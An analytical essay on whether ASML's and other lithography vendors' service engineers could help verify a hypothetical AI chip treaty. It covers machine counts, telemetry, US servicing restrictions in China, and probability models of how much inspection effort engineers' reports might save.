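# Using lithography vendors' service engineers to reduce treaty inspection costs

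## What would treaty inspectors check at a lithography machine?

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that prints the circuit pattern. A lithography machine, or scanner, projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material, shifts the wafer slightly, and repeats until copies of the pattern cover it. The chip factory, or fab, then etches or fills the printed shapes and sends the wafer back for the next layer, repeating this dozens of times. Every advanced AI chip is made this way, and very few companies can build the machines. The largest is ASML, a Dutch firm.

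Some researchers who fear catastrophe from advanced AI have proposed treaties that would limit or monitor the making of AI chips. No such treaty exists. If governments signed one, an international inspectorate would need to know where the lithography machines are and what they are doing, and sending inspectors to look costs money. ASML and the other vendors of these machines already send service engineers into customers' fabs to install and repair them. Those engineers could perhaps do part of the inspectors' work cheaply, depending on what the inspectors would have to find out.

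### Two kinds of machine

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest layers of a chip. A laser inside the machine vaporises droplets of tin to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine is racing* (2026) describes the machines as the size of a bus. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older method, uses 193-nanometre light and a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets the lens focus more sharply.

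Wavelength matters because it limits how small a machine can print. The smallest feature in a single exposure is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens handles, and k is a factor that engineers can push towards 0.25 but no lower. ASML's standard EUV machines have an NA of 0.33 and print 13-nanometre features, which means a k of about 0.32. Immersion machines have an NA of 1.35 and reach about 38 nanometres with a k of about 0.27, so they can't print much smaller in a single exposure.

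A chipmaker can get past the limit by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, but this is slow. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, the "7-nanometre" generation of chips (a trade name, not a measurement) takes up to 34 patterning steps with immersion machines and nine with EUV. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC still made a phone processor for Huawei with repeated exposures.

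A treaty that covered only EUV would leave open the slower route of using immersion machines, but one that also covered immersion would affect much of ordinary chipmaking. Even a 3-nanometre chip uses EUV for only a handful of layers and immersion machines for most of the others. The term "DUV" would be much too broad for a treaty because, as SemiAnalysis points out, it includes two older kinds of machine besides immersion, and Nikon released the first DUV machine in 1988. The treaty would have to list models or set performance limits, and inspectors would then have to tell one model from another.

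### What the published proposals ask for

The main reason to monitor the machines as well as the chips is that the machines last longer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI chip is useful for a few years while the equipment that makes it can produce chips for many more, so a country could join, build up its fabs and then withdraw. Their Article VI presumes approval when members sell each other AI chips, but it requires consensus on the treaty's governing council before any AI chipmaking equipment changes hands, and it presumes refusal for non-members. They list EUV machines among the inputs to monitor but leave the monitoring methods to a future annex.

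Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, goes further into method, while stressing that his scheme is an illustration and not a recommendation. States would declare the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip and of every machine that makes them. He then works through how a state might cheat:

- It could declare its machines truthfully and under-report their output. Inspectors could answer with instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on the fab's purchases of materials, and monitoring of everything that leaves the gates.
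- It could hide extra machines inside a declared fab. That calls for searches, and for comparing the building with its declared design to find secret rooms.
- It could build a secret fab. Here inspectors depend on satellites and other national intelligence, on suppliers' sales records, and on the right to demand a visit to a suspect site.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that the number of lithography machines in a fab limits how many chips it can make, and the type of machine shows what sort of chips are possible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a central register of chip production facilities, with inspectors who audit inventories, use cameras and interview employees. They think tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines would probably prevent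 covert chip production for years.

Lithography is not a main focus of this literature, though. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found fab inspections in three of them and export controls on fab equipment in two. They think a fab for frontier chips is too large and complex for anyone to build covertly today. If dangerous AI systems come to need less computing power, a smaller and cruder fab would be enough, and tracking the equipment would then strengthen the controls. They expect hidden data centres to become impossible to find before hidden fabs do. If they are right, machine inspections would be a second line of defence for some time, and a treaty body with a tight budget might reasonably want them to be cheap.

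None of these five works gives vendors' staff a part in verification in its provisions on fabs and equipment. Baker would instead monitor the vendors, checking their sales and perhaps putting cameras at the most important suppliers. The nearest parallel concerns suppliers of chip-design software. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes a suggestion that authorities collaborate with three of them, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, to make sure that nobody uses the software in breach of an agreement. This would also use suppliers' knowledge of their customers to help verify a treaty, but it would not involve anyone inspecting a customer's plant.

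### The facts to verify

Taken together, the proposals imply six things that an inspectorate would want to establish about lithography machines.

- Each declared machine exists, and its serial number and model match the declaration.
- It stands in the fab where the state says it stands.
- It is running, or it is idle if the treaty requires that. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists satellite images and electricity monitoring as ways to confirm that a whole fab has shut down, but neither would show much about one idle machine in a busy building.
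- It exposes about as many wafers as the chipmaker reports.
- Nobody has upgraded or moved it since the last check without saying so.
- There are no undeclared machines, in that fab or anywhere else.

Wafer counts matter because the ceiling on output that Wasil and colleagues describe is loose. According to Tom's Hardware, a recent immersion machine handles 295 wafers an hour, so if a 7-nanometre wafer needs 34 passes, the machine can finish at most eight or nine wafers an hour. A recent EUV machine handles 195, and with nine passes per wafer it could finish about 21. Real output is lower because machines stop for maintenance, and it also depends on which layers the chipmaker assigns to which machine. An inspector who knows only how many machines a fab has can't tell how close the fab is to its limit.

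Upgrades can raise a site's maximum output without adding machines, so a count of machines would miss the gain. The same EUV model can go from 195 to 230 wafers an hour, a gain of 18 per cent. Chipmakers in China have also been upgrading immersion machines designed for earlier generations of chips, and Tom's Hardware expects that this could recover a meaningful amount of capacity for the most advanced chips that DUV machines can make.

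Even a perfect wafer count doesn't show what the wafers were for, because some of the same production processes are used for both phone processors and AI chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the finished products are easy to tell apart, for example because AI chips carry a large amount of high-bandwidth memory. The check at the machine therefore measures capacity, and somebody has to examine the chips at a later stage.

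For each of these facts, the inspectorate also has to decide whose data to trust. Copying a figure from the chipmaker's log doesn't verify it, and copying it from the vendor's database only means trusting the vendor instead. To verify a figure independently, the inspectorate has to make the measurement itself or authenticate the data well enough to know that nobody has altered them.

### How many machines there are

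ASML counts 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned ones, with none in China. It circulated these figures in Washington in 2026, when American officials suspected that a machine had reached China. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) relays the numbers. ASML was counting its own products while under suspicion, but its count is probably still the best available, since no other company has ever sold EUV machines commercially.

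Inspectors would also need to check the 26 retired machines. Baker warns that a state could report chipmaking machines as destroyed and secretly divert them, so he would have inspectors watch the destruction. The fleet is also growing quickly. According to The Decoder, ASML planned to build at least 60 standard EUV machines in 2026, nearly a fifth of the number in use.

Immersion machines are harder to count. The two estimates for China are both unofficial. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group that wants a ban on selling these machines to China, estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* calls the total plausible but some of the detail questionable, because nobody can reconstruct the group's yearly figures from ASML's published accounts and it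 is unclear how many of the machines still work. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous @lithos_graphein (2026), estimates that 350 are in operation. The two numbers are close, but one counts imports and the other working machines, so they support each other less than they seem to. The import figure also leaves out machines in fabs that multinational companies own in China, which a treaty would surely include.

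So over 300 is a fair estimate for China alone. The world total must be much higher, since ASML sold 260 immersion machines in 2024 and 2025 combined.

ASML's records would not cover every machine. Nikon and Canon of Japan also sell DUV machines, as do emerging Chinese firms, according to The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. In July 2026 the news site The Information reported, citing anonymous sources, that a state-backed company in Shanghai would produce about five immersion machines that year and around 20 in 2027. Analysts quoted in CNA's *China's home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (2026) were doubtful, and one said similar earlier reports had proved false. If the machines are built, no foreign vendor will have installed them or know their serial numbers.

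### The four parties and the cost of a visit

Four parties would have a stake in each inspection. The state signs the treaty, declares the machines on its territory and answers for any breach. The chipmaker owns the machines and runs the fab. The vendor built the machines and maintains them. The inspectorate is the only party whose job is to be sceptical, and it has to satisfy all the other member states that the declaration is true.

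An inspection visit requires staff days, travel and training. Baker cites an estimate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, may need up to ten inspectors for seven to 14 days to verify the stock at one large nuclear plant. A lithography check should be much smaller, because bus-sized machines are easier to count than powder and pellets. Training could be the harder part. Baker also considered having inspectors examine chipmaking machines to confirm that they build required security features into chips. He thought this might be more technically challenging and disruptive than inspecting the chips, and might put secrets at greater risk.

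Inspections also burden the chipmaker. The machines are in cleanrooms, where dust from a visitor can spoil wafers, so an inspector needs a suit, some instruction and an escort. If the check requires the machine to stop, the fab loses production on equipment that costs around $200 million. An EUV machine that handles 195 wafers an hour loses 4,680 exposures if it stops for a day.

The number of trips looks manageable. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern fabs. Monthly visits to all of them would come to fewer than 960 a year, about a third of the roughly 2,900 field inspections that he reports for the IAEA. Including memory makers such as SK Hynix and Micron would raise the total, but not enough to make it unmanageable. The small number of trips also limits how much money using service engineers could save, since inspecting fabs may cost little compared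 with inspecting data centres.

Inside the fab, however, inspectors can't economise in the way they could with chips. Baker's formula for the number of items to sample at random, in one round of checks, is

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

where N is the number of items, M the number that a serious violation would involve, and p the chance of catching it. For chips, M is in the thousands. He assumes 2.5 billion chips and a violation that takes at least 10,000 of them, and finds that examining some 580,000 a year, about 0.02 per cent, gives a 90 per cent chance of detection.

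Sampling saves much less work with 314 EUV machines. If a serious violation means ten missing machines, inspectors must see about 71. If it means one, the chance of noticing equals the share of machines they look at, so 90 per cent confidence takes 283 of the 314. A fab needs more than one machine, so negotiators might accept a looser standard. But the stricter the standard, the closer the inspectorate comes to needing someone at nearly every machine.

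## Where are vendors' service engineers present, and what can they see?

ASML already comes close to having enough people in place for a strict treaty that needs someone at nearly every machine. According to ASML's *Customer Support*, a recruitment page, over 10,000 support engineers look after more than 5,000 lithography machines in fabs around the world. Elsewhere ASML gives a figure of around 10,000 employees that includes applications specialists, who adjust the machines to suit a customer's products, so not all of them repair machines. Support runs day and night because a stopped machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute.

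### The daily routine

ASML's *Our business strategy* profiles Edison Alameda, who supports EUV machines from Chandler, Arizona. He starts at seven by reading the pass-down report, a summary of the customer's problems over the previous 12 hours and what the night team did about them. He shares out the urgent jobs with his colleagues, and by eight he is preparing to present his analysis at a meeting with the customer.

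Alameda's first-line colleagues work on the machine in the cleanroom. As a second-line engineer, he reads data traces from the machine remotely and coordinates the repair. He specialises in positioning, which covers the stage that carries the wafer and the stage that carries the reticle, the master plate with the circuit pattern on it. The local team solves about 95 per cent of problems and can call on ASML's regional network for the rest.

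The pass-down report is the closest thing in this routine to an inspection record, but it lists problems, so a machine that ran all night without a fault may barely appear in it. Alameda also has to ask the customer for extra time on a machine, and he does so only when he can justify it. So first-line engineers have access to a machine when the chipmaker allows it, usually because something has broken or maintenance is due.

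ASML's staff also install new machines and run the qualification tests that show a machine prints accurately enough for production. They upgrade old machines and move them between sites. The records from this work have to last a long time because machines can stay in use for many years. The first machine that ASML engineer Teun Dingemans installed, almost 18 years ago, is still producing chips.

Applications specialists probably know more about a fab's output than the engineers who do repairs, so they would be more useful to an inspectorate that wanted wafer counts. They gather information about the customer's production and have software that looks for places where a fab could be more productive.

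### How many engineers there are for each machine

ASML's figures imply about two support staff per machine. Each person works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, and more than 1,000 of the staff work at the company's headquarters in Veldhoven, so on average fewer than one engineer is on duty for every two machines at any moment. Engineers must move between machines, and nobody watches one machine all day.

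The average combines EUV and immersion machines because ASML's staffing figures don't separate them, but EUV machines take more work. *Our business strategy* describes EUV as still relying heavily on human expertise even as AI takes over more of the diagnosis, and The Straits Times' *US tells ASML it is concerned China may have top chip tool*, a Bloomberg story, describes the machines as needing constant upkeep from ASML employees. Fabs tend to have several EUV machines close together, so an engineer there for one could look at the others.

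Immersion machines need specialised maintenance only about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and ASML often does this on site in China. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, claims that DUV machines need constant servicing from the engineers who build them. Both groups want to stop ASML servicing machines in China, so both have a reason to stress how much the machines depend on it. They may also be describing different work, since small repairs can be frequent while major maintenance is rare. If only the six-monthly work needs the vendor, its engineers would see an immersion machine about as often as an inspector on a fairly relaxed schedule would.

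Comparable figures for Nikon and Canon are hard to find, so any claim about how their service staff differ from ASML's would be a guess. The two companies matter less for advanced chips. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party puts ASML's share of the lithography market at about 83 per cent and describes Nikon and Canon as strong in older kinds of chip. The American Enterprise Institute gives ASML 90 per cent of immersion shipments. A treaty limited to EUV would need only ASML's cooperation, but one that covered immersion machines would also need at least Nikon's, to cover the remaining tenth or so of shipments.

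### What the machine reports, and why moving it is hard

ASML's machines produce real-time data from over 100,000 sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that move things). Much of this data serves the machine's own control system, and the number of sensors and actuators doesn't measure how much data leaves the fab. Some does, because second-line support engineers read traces remotely and continuously monitor the machines' health on dashboards.

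ASML gave its fullest description of this telemetry in a document for Washington, when the company was under suspicion. According to The Straits Times, the document gives a count of 314 EUV machines and says ASML can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV machines. It also says customers can't remove or relocate a machine without ASML, because doing so requires specialised handling.

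On this account, telemetry shows whether a machine is working normally and still connected, but not necessarily where it is. A connection could be lost because someone is moving the machine, the fab's network has failed, or the chipmaker has disconnected the machine to protect its secrets. ASML would know that something had happened, but would have to call the customer or send someone to find out why. Even then, a government might not accept ASML's word.

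A chipmaker would plausibly need the vendor's help to relocate an EUV machine. The machine weighs 180 tons, according to IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026). ASML sells relocation as a project with its own planning, rented tooling and install engineers who follow standard sequences, and a chipmaker that tried to do without them could easily ruin the machine. But that risk only protects against someone who wants the machine to work afterwards, since a state that wanted to study the parts could accept some damage.

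ASML made the claim about EUV machines only. Its relocation service also covers other machines, but ASML advertises a smooth process and less lost time, which sounds more like a convenience than a necessity. Perhaps a skilled customer could move an immersion machine without help, and an inspectorate should treat that as possible until ASML shows otherwise.

### What an engineer could tell an inspector

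The table rates how much a service engineer could learn from ordinary work about each fact an inspectorate would want to verify, and about three harder ones. The ratings are inferences from the work ASML describes, and some could prove wrong in a real fab.

| Fact | Can the engineer know it? | What limits the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The machine exists, and its model and serial number match the declaration | Sees it directly | Only for machines the vendor services |
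| It stands in the declared fab | Sees it directly | Only on the day of a visit |
| It is running or idle | Sees it directly on a visit; could infer it from telemetry at other times | The chipmaker could cut the data link |
| It exposes as many wafers as the chipmaker reports | Could infer it | Needs access to the machine's logs |
| Nobody has upgraded it | Sees it directly if the vendor did the work; otherwise could infer it | Another firm's changes may not be obvious |
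| Nobody has moved it | Could infer it | Easier for EUV than for immersion |
| The same fab has no undeclared machines | Could infer it in part | The engineer sees only some rooms |
| No undeclared machines exist elsewhere | Cannot know it | The vendor knows only what it sold |
| Which chip the machine is printing | Usually cannot know it | The design belongs to the chipmaker or its client |
| Where the chips go | Cannot know it | They leave the machine unfinished |
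| What happens in other fabs | Cannot know it | The vendor can compare its own customers |

Service engineers are best able to report a machine's identity and location. They have to know its model and configuration to order parts, and a machine the size of a bus is hard to mistake for something else. These are also the facts inspectors could check most quickly, so using engineers saves travel but little expert work.

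Wafer counts are harder to get from a machine's log. A machine could plausibly log each exposure of a wafer, or pass, but the same wafer comes back many times for different layers. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that one of the immersion machines common in China could make at most 2.4 million passes a year. That is about 70,000 wafers if each needs 34 passes, as Tom's Hardware reckons for a 7-nanometre chip, or 240,000 if each needs ten. An engineer would need to know the chipmaker's process to convert passes into wafers, and the wafers may also go through other machines in the same fab. The inspectorate would probably do better to ask the chipmaker to declare passes instead of wafers.

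The engineer might be able to guess roughly how advanced the chip is. Many exposures of the same layer suggest that a chipmaker is using an immersion machine to print features too small to print in a single exposure. The number of exposures wouldn't distinguish an AI chip from a phone processor made by the same process. AI chips are usually much larger, but a chipmaker normally prints as many copies of a small chip as will fit in one exposure, so the machine exposes a similar area for both. The reticle carries the chip's pattern, but an engineer can repair the stage that holds the reticle without studying the pattern.

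Applications specialists who have helped a customer tune a particular layer may know more, but they don't necessarily know which product the layer belongs to. A fab that makes chips for many clients may print AI chips and phone processors on the same day. Alameda describes using the data he needs while respecting the sensitivity of the customer's information, so the job already trains people not to be curious about the rest.

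Finished wafers are often cut, tested and packaged in another building or country. A service engineer has no ordinary reason to follow them, so inspectors would have to trace the chips by other means.

The vendor as a company can see across fabs in a way that an engineer working in one of them can't. Alameda's team shares knowledge with colleagues in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe, and ASML's service records presumably cover every fab that calls it. If a chipmaker declared that it had moved a machine from one site to another, ASML could check both sites. An inspectorate would get more from the vendor's central records than from any one engineer's notes, though both would miss work that ASML doesn't do.

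### Limits on servicing in China

Those gaps could soon grow in China, where governments disagree about whether foreign engineers should work. The US bars its companies and citizens from maintaining and repairing some chipmaking equipment already there. The Straits Times reports that the Dutch and Japanese governments have resisted a similar ban on their own engineers. A Dutch ASML engineer may therefore be able to do a job that an American colleague can't.

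Dutch and Japanese controls deal mainly with sales. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 and extended its controls to the best immersion machines in 2023. The Hague took over licensing of two older immersion models from Washington in September 2024, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X. Nikon and Canon need Japanese government licences for exports to China, according to *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*, a Vietnamese news article from VietTimes.

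The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill in the US Congress, would push the allies to go further. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it on 2 April 2026 (Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). The original House text was meant to get allied governments to require licences for servicing at listed fabs and to refuse them as a matter of policy. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, servicing included remote as well as in-person maintenance. That version might have ended remote diagnosis along with the visits, and perhaps the data link used for it.

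The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April by 36 votes to 8. The committee's substitute text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), works in steps:

- US officials list the critical equipment and the Chinese and other fabs that make advanced chips.
- They negotiate with allied governments, which have 240 days to adopt matching controls. The commerce secretary can extend this once, by up to 60 days.
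- If an ally hasn't matched them by then, the secretary must extend US controls to that ally's exports and require a licence for all servicing at the listed fabs.
- The whole act expires after five years.

The substitute no longer requires officials to refuse every servicing licence. They must instead certify each year that they review such licences "under the same standard", and the preceding clause describes a presumption of denial for exports. Lawyers could dispute whether that presumption also applies to servicing. A Senate version intended for the annual defence bill has a shorter time limit of 150 days and a waiver of up to 90 days, according to amuse on X, and it singles out fabs tied to SMIC, Huawei and China's large memory makers.

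In late November negotiators were still deciding whether to put the bill into the defence package. By 4 December they had the last approval they needed, from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported this from unnamed sources before the text was public. It also reported a softer rule on servicing, under which companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. The Dutch government and the European Commission oppose the bill, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December.

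A ban on servicing would remove ASML's engineers from the Chinese fabs that other countries would most want to watch. Under a permit requirement, some visits would continue, and each application would give a government a record of which machine needed work and where. But supporters of these controls want the machines to wear out, while a treaty that used service engineers as observers would need the visits to continue, so the two policies would be hard to run together in the same fab.

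### Machines that no vendor's engineer attends

Huawei's own fabs are the clearest case of fabs already closed to ASML. The United States has cut Huawei off from nearly all technology and used its powers over foreign companies to extend the restrictions to ASML. The rules are looser for some of Huawei's partners. Trump administration officials told Bloomberg that ASML had been giving technical support to one of them, SwaySure, and US rules still allow some foreign business of this kind. Vendor engineers may therefore be able to enter some partners' fabs.

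Many chipmakers also do some of the servicing themselves. ASML runs training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan where customers' engineers learn to troubleshoot and maintain its machines. The more a chipmaker's engineers learn to do, the less often they need ASML's engineers on site, which gives ASML fewer chances to observe the fab.

Sources disagree about what would happen if ASML stopped servicing China's immersion machines altogether. FDD Action thinks Huawei's fleet could be obsolete within a few years. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (December 2026), the pseudonymous lithography specialist Lithos Graphein thinks the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and mine their data. The Select Committee argues that fabs can't keep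 production lines commercially competitive without their toolmakers, which is a weaker claim than saying they can't keep the lines running.

I'd put more weight on the Chinese machines staying in use, at least for some years.

Industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times estimate that only about 40 per cent of the advanced chips China prints with DUV machines are usable, compared with the usual 80 per cent. Chipmakers that accept such losses, often with state money, might also accept badly maintained machines. Whether or not they do, ASML's engineers would no longer be there to see the machines.

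Second-hand machines are another gap, because ASML learns about a new owner only if it handles the move or the new owner asks for help. The Select Committee wants to stop exporters from selling chipmaking equipment to anyone except its final user, and to require location tracking, which suggests that it sees resale as a real route for diversion. The 26 retired EUV machines are also a gap, because service engineers don't visit machines that no longer run.

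Chinese engineers would service the few machines made in China. A treaty could ask Chinese vendors to report as well, though other governments might not trust a state-backed company to report on its own country's fabs.

EUV may not remain an exception. IO+ cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. A prototype is far from a machine that can run in a fab every day, but ASML's telemetry can't detect a machine that ASML didn't build.

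ASML's sales and installation records could expose an undeclared fab that bought the company's machines openly. But no vendor's engineer would have a reason to visit an undeclared fab that used resold or Chinese machines and maintained them itself. Service engineers therefore help most with machines that states have already declared.

### When a machine stops asking for service

An inspectorate might still learn something useful when a machine's owner stops calling for service. An EUV machine that needs constant upkeep can't keep working for long without ASML, so the machine is probably idle, broken or in somebody else's hands.

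Missed maintenance is a much slower signal for an immersion machine. If major maintenance is due every six months, someone could move the machine the day after a visit and miss no appointment for half a year. A chipmaker may also stop requesting service for many innocent reasons. It may have trained its own staff, hired a local contractor or shut the machine down because orders fell.

A machine's silence is a good reason to visit when silence is rare, but restrictions on servicing would make it common. Suppose that one of the 314 EUV machines has gone missing and fallen silent, and that 1 per cent of the others are silent for ordinary reasons. There would be about three false alarms, so an inspector who followed up a silent machine would have roughly a one in four chance of finding the missing one. If one of the 340 or so DUV machines in Chinese fabs were missing and 5 per cent of the others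 were innocently silent, there would be about 17 false alarms and the chance would fall to about 6 per cent. If Washington refused permission to service half of the DUV machines, around 170 would fall silent together and the chance would be below 1 per cent. The 1 and 5 per cent figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

It would also miss a chipmaker that kept its machine in place and secretly ran more wafers through it. That machine would still need service, perhaps more than before, since VietTimes reports that repeated exposures wear the machines faster. Parts orders that seemed too high for a fab's declared workload could be a better clue than a lack of service requests. ASML meets over 99 per cent of parts requests within 24 hours from stores near its customers, so it must already keep the records needed for this comparison.

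## How much inspection could their reports replace?

Service engineers can confirm which machine stands in a fab more easily than they can say what it produced, so their reports could replace only part of an inspector's work. How large a part depends on what the inspectorate hopes to save:

- **Labour.** An engineer does a task in the fab, such as photographing a serial number, that an inspector would otherwise travel to do.
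- **Information.** Engineers' reports show inspectors which fabs to look at, so they waste fewer visits.
- **Skill.** The inspectorate hires and trains fewer lithography experts, because the engineers already know the machines.

### Labour, information and skill

The IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) describes an inspector's day. A team of two to ten people drives to the plant, sometimes for hours, clears security in about half an hour, meets the operator and starts checking the accounting records. In the afternoon the inspectors put on protective clothing and work for four to six hours, carrying up to 15 kilograms of equipment. They check cameras, examine seals or count fuel assemblies in a pond. In the evening they meet the plant's staff again and divide up the work of writing the report.

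A service engineer who is already in the cleanroom could do much of the work an inspector would do in an afternoon. But if even one task still needs an inspector, someone has to travel to the site and go through security anyway. Engineers' reports save the inspectorate much labour only when they let it cancel whole visits.

Instruments could save some of the same labour. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) says that remote data transmission relieves inspectors of collecting data at plants. An inspectorate that put its own cameras and seals on lithography machines would get that benefit without relying on an engineer's honesty.

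Cameras and seals don't replace a person who is there every day, but resident inspectors are very expensive. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* how, under a 1987 missile treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. That is nearly 11,000 person-days a year, about three-quarters of the time the IAEA's inspectors spend in the field worldwide. No treaty body could station that many inspectors at every fab, but vendors already keep engineers at many of them.

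The IAEA's experience suggests that better information changes where inspectors go more than how often they travel. Its staff identify the ways a state could obtain material for a weapon, estimate how long each would take, and assign more checks to the quickest routes and the sensitive materials. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied a refined version of this method to 45 states, with very little effect on the total number of field checks. But its aim was to stay within existing resources, so an inspectorate that set out to cut visits might save more.

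Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an AI treaty use continuous monitoring of sources such as electricity and chip-export data, with on-site inspections when something looks wrong, when a state asks, or routinely at the most important facilities. Engineers' reports would fit that design as another data source, although the researchers don't suggest it.

Relying on the engineers' expertise is the most tempting saving because inspectors take so long to train. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course, and 11 people finished it in the year to June 2025. Pay could make recruitment harder. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Lithography engineers probably earn much less, so the gap should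 be narrower for fab inspections. A bigger problem than recruitment is that an inspector who doesn't understand the machine can't tell when an engineer is wrong.

### The detection formula

Let r be the chance that an engineer's report reveals a violation, and q the chance that an inspection does. A violation escapes only if both miss it. If the two are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, the chance of detection is

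1 − (1 − r)(1 − q)

For a target of 90 per cent, q must be (0.9 − r) / (1 − r). The saving then depends on how much effort each point of q takes, which differs between the two sampling standards for the 314 EUV machines. If inspectors must catch a single missing machine, effort is proportional to q. If they must catch a loss of ten, much of their effort goes into the last few points of q. Reports replace those points, so the saving is larger.

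| r | q needed for 90% detection | Effort saved, one missing machine | Effort saved, ten missing machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.38 | 0.84 | 7% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 11% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 44% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Under the one-machine standard, reports that catch half of all violations (r = 0.5) save only a ninth of the inspection work. Most of the saving comes as r rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The reports save less under a stricter target. If the treaty required a 99 per cent chance of detecting one missing machine, reports with r = 0.5 would save only about 1 per cent of the work.

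### Presence, noticing and reporting

An engineer's report reveals a violation only if an engineer is present, notices the problem and reports it:

r = presence × noticing × reporting

Nobody has measured the three chances, so suppose for illustration that they are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.38, which makes q about 0.84 and gives the 7 per cent and 21 per cent savings in the table.

Under the one-machine standard, the saving would rise only from 7 to 7.4 per cent if an engineer were always present, and to 10 per cent if engineers noticed everything. Raising the chance of reporting from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase it to 24 per cent. Reporting is also the hardest of the three to guess, because the engineer's employer depends on the chipmaker's orders. Even if engineers reported everything they noticed, r would be 0.76 and the saving 35 per cent, so inspectors would still have to do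 about two-thirds of the work.

Several engineers might see the same machine. If three of them noticed a violation and each decided independently whether to report it, the chance of at least one report would be 0.875, and the saving would rise to 22 per cent. But they share an employer and probably a manager, so whatever stopped one from reporting might stop the others too.

The chance that an engineer notices a violation also depends on its type. An engineer sent to repair a machine would notice if it were missing, but false wafer counts may be harder to spot. If engineers noticed only a fifth of them, r would be about 0.1 and the reports would save about 1 per cent of the effort of checking wafer counts.

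### Using reports to choose which fabs to visit

The formula treats a report as proof of a violation. An inspectorate would more likely treat it as a reason to send inspectors, so it would also have to pay for visits prompted by false alarms.

Suppose one of 80 fabs hides a violation that any inspector who visited would find. The engineers' reports raise suspicions about ten fabs, and there is a 38 per cent chance that the violation is at one of them. Inspectors visit those ten and pick the rest at random. For a 90 per cent chance of finding the violation, they must visit 69 fabs, compared with 72 without the reports, a saving of about 4 per cent. For a 50 per cent chance, they must visit 24 instead of 40, a saving of 40 per cent.

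Reports therefore help most when an inspectorate can't afford to look nearly everywhere. The inspectorate could also keep its 40 visits and use the reports to raise its chance of success from 50 to about 65 per cent. That may be more realistic, as inspectorates are rarely well funded. In World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint*, Massimo Aparo, who heads the IAEA's safeguards department, calls its operating environment more financially strained than ever.

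### Where the formula breaks

The value of r is zero at an undeclared fab that no vendor's engineer visits, and zero or close to it wherever the state controls what the engineers report. A government planning to cheat would choose such a place, so an average r across all fabs would be misleading. If the inspectorate had cut q to 0.84, the chance of catching this cheat would be 84 per cent instead of 90. If it had trusted r = 0.8 and cut q to 0.5, the chance would be 50 per cent. The inspectorate should cut visits only at fabs where it has good reason to believe the reports, and keep its search for undeclared fabs at full strength.

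That search would be hard even with full inspection powers. In 2024 the IAEA applied its widest set of powers in 137 states and concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could reach that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

The two checks may not be independent at declared fabs either. A false serial plate might fool both an engineer and an inspector, and a chipmaker's doctored log would mislead both if both relied on it. Suppose that a common cause defeats both checks in 5 per cent of cases, and that r and q are still the checks' overall success rates. Then q must be about 0.87 instead of 0.84, and the saving under the one-machine standard falls from 7 per cent to 4. If a common cause defeats both checks in 10 per cent of cases, the saving disappears, because at most 90 per cent of violations can then be caught and the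 inspectors have to catch all of those.

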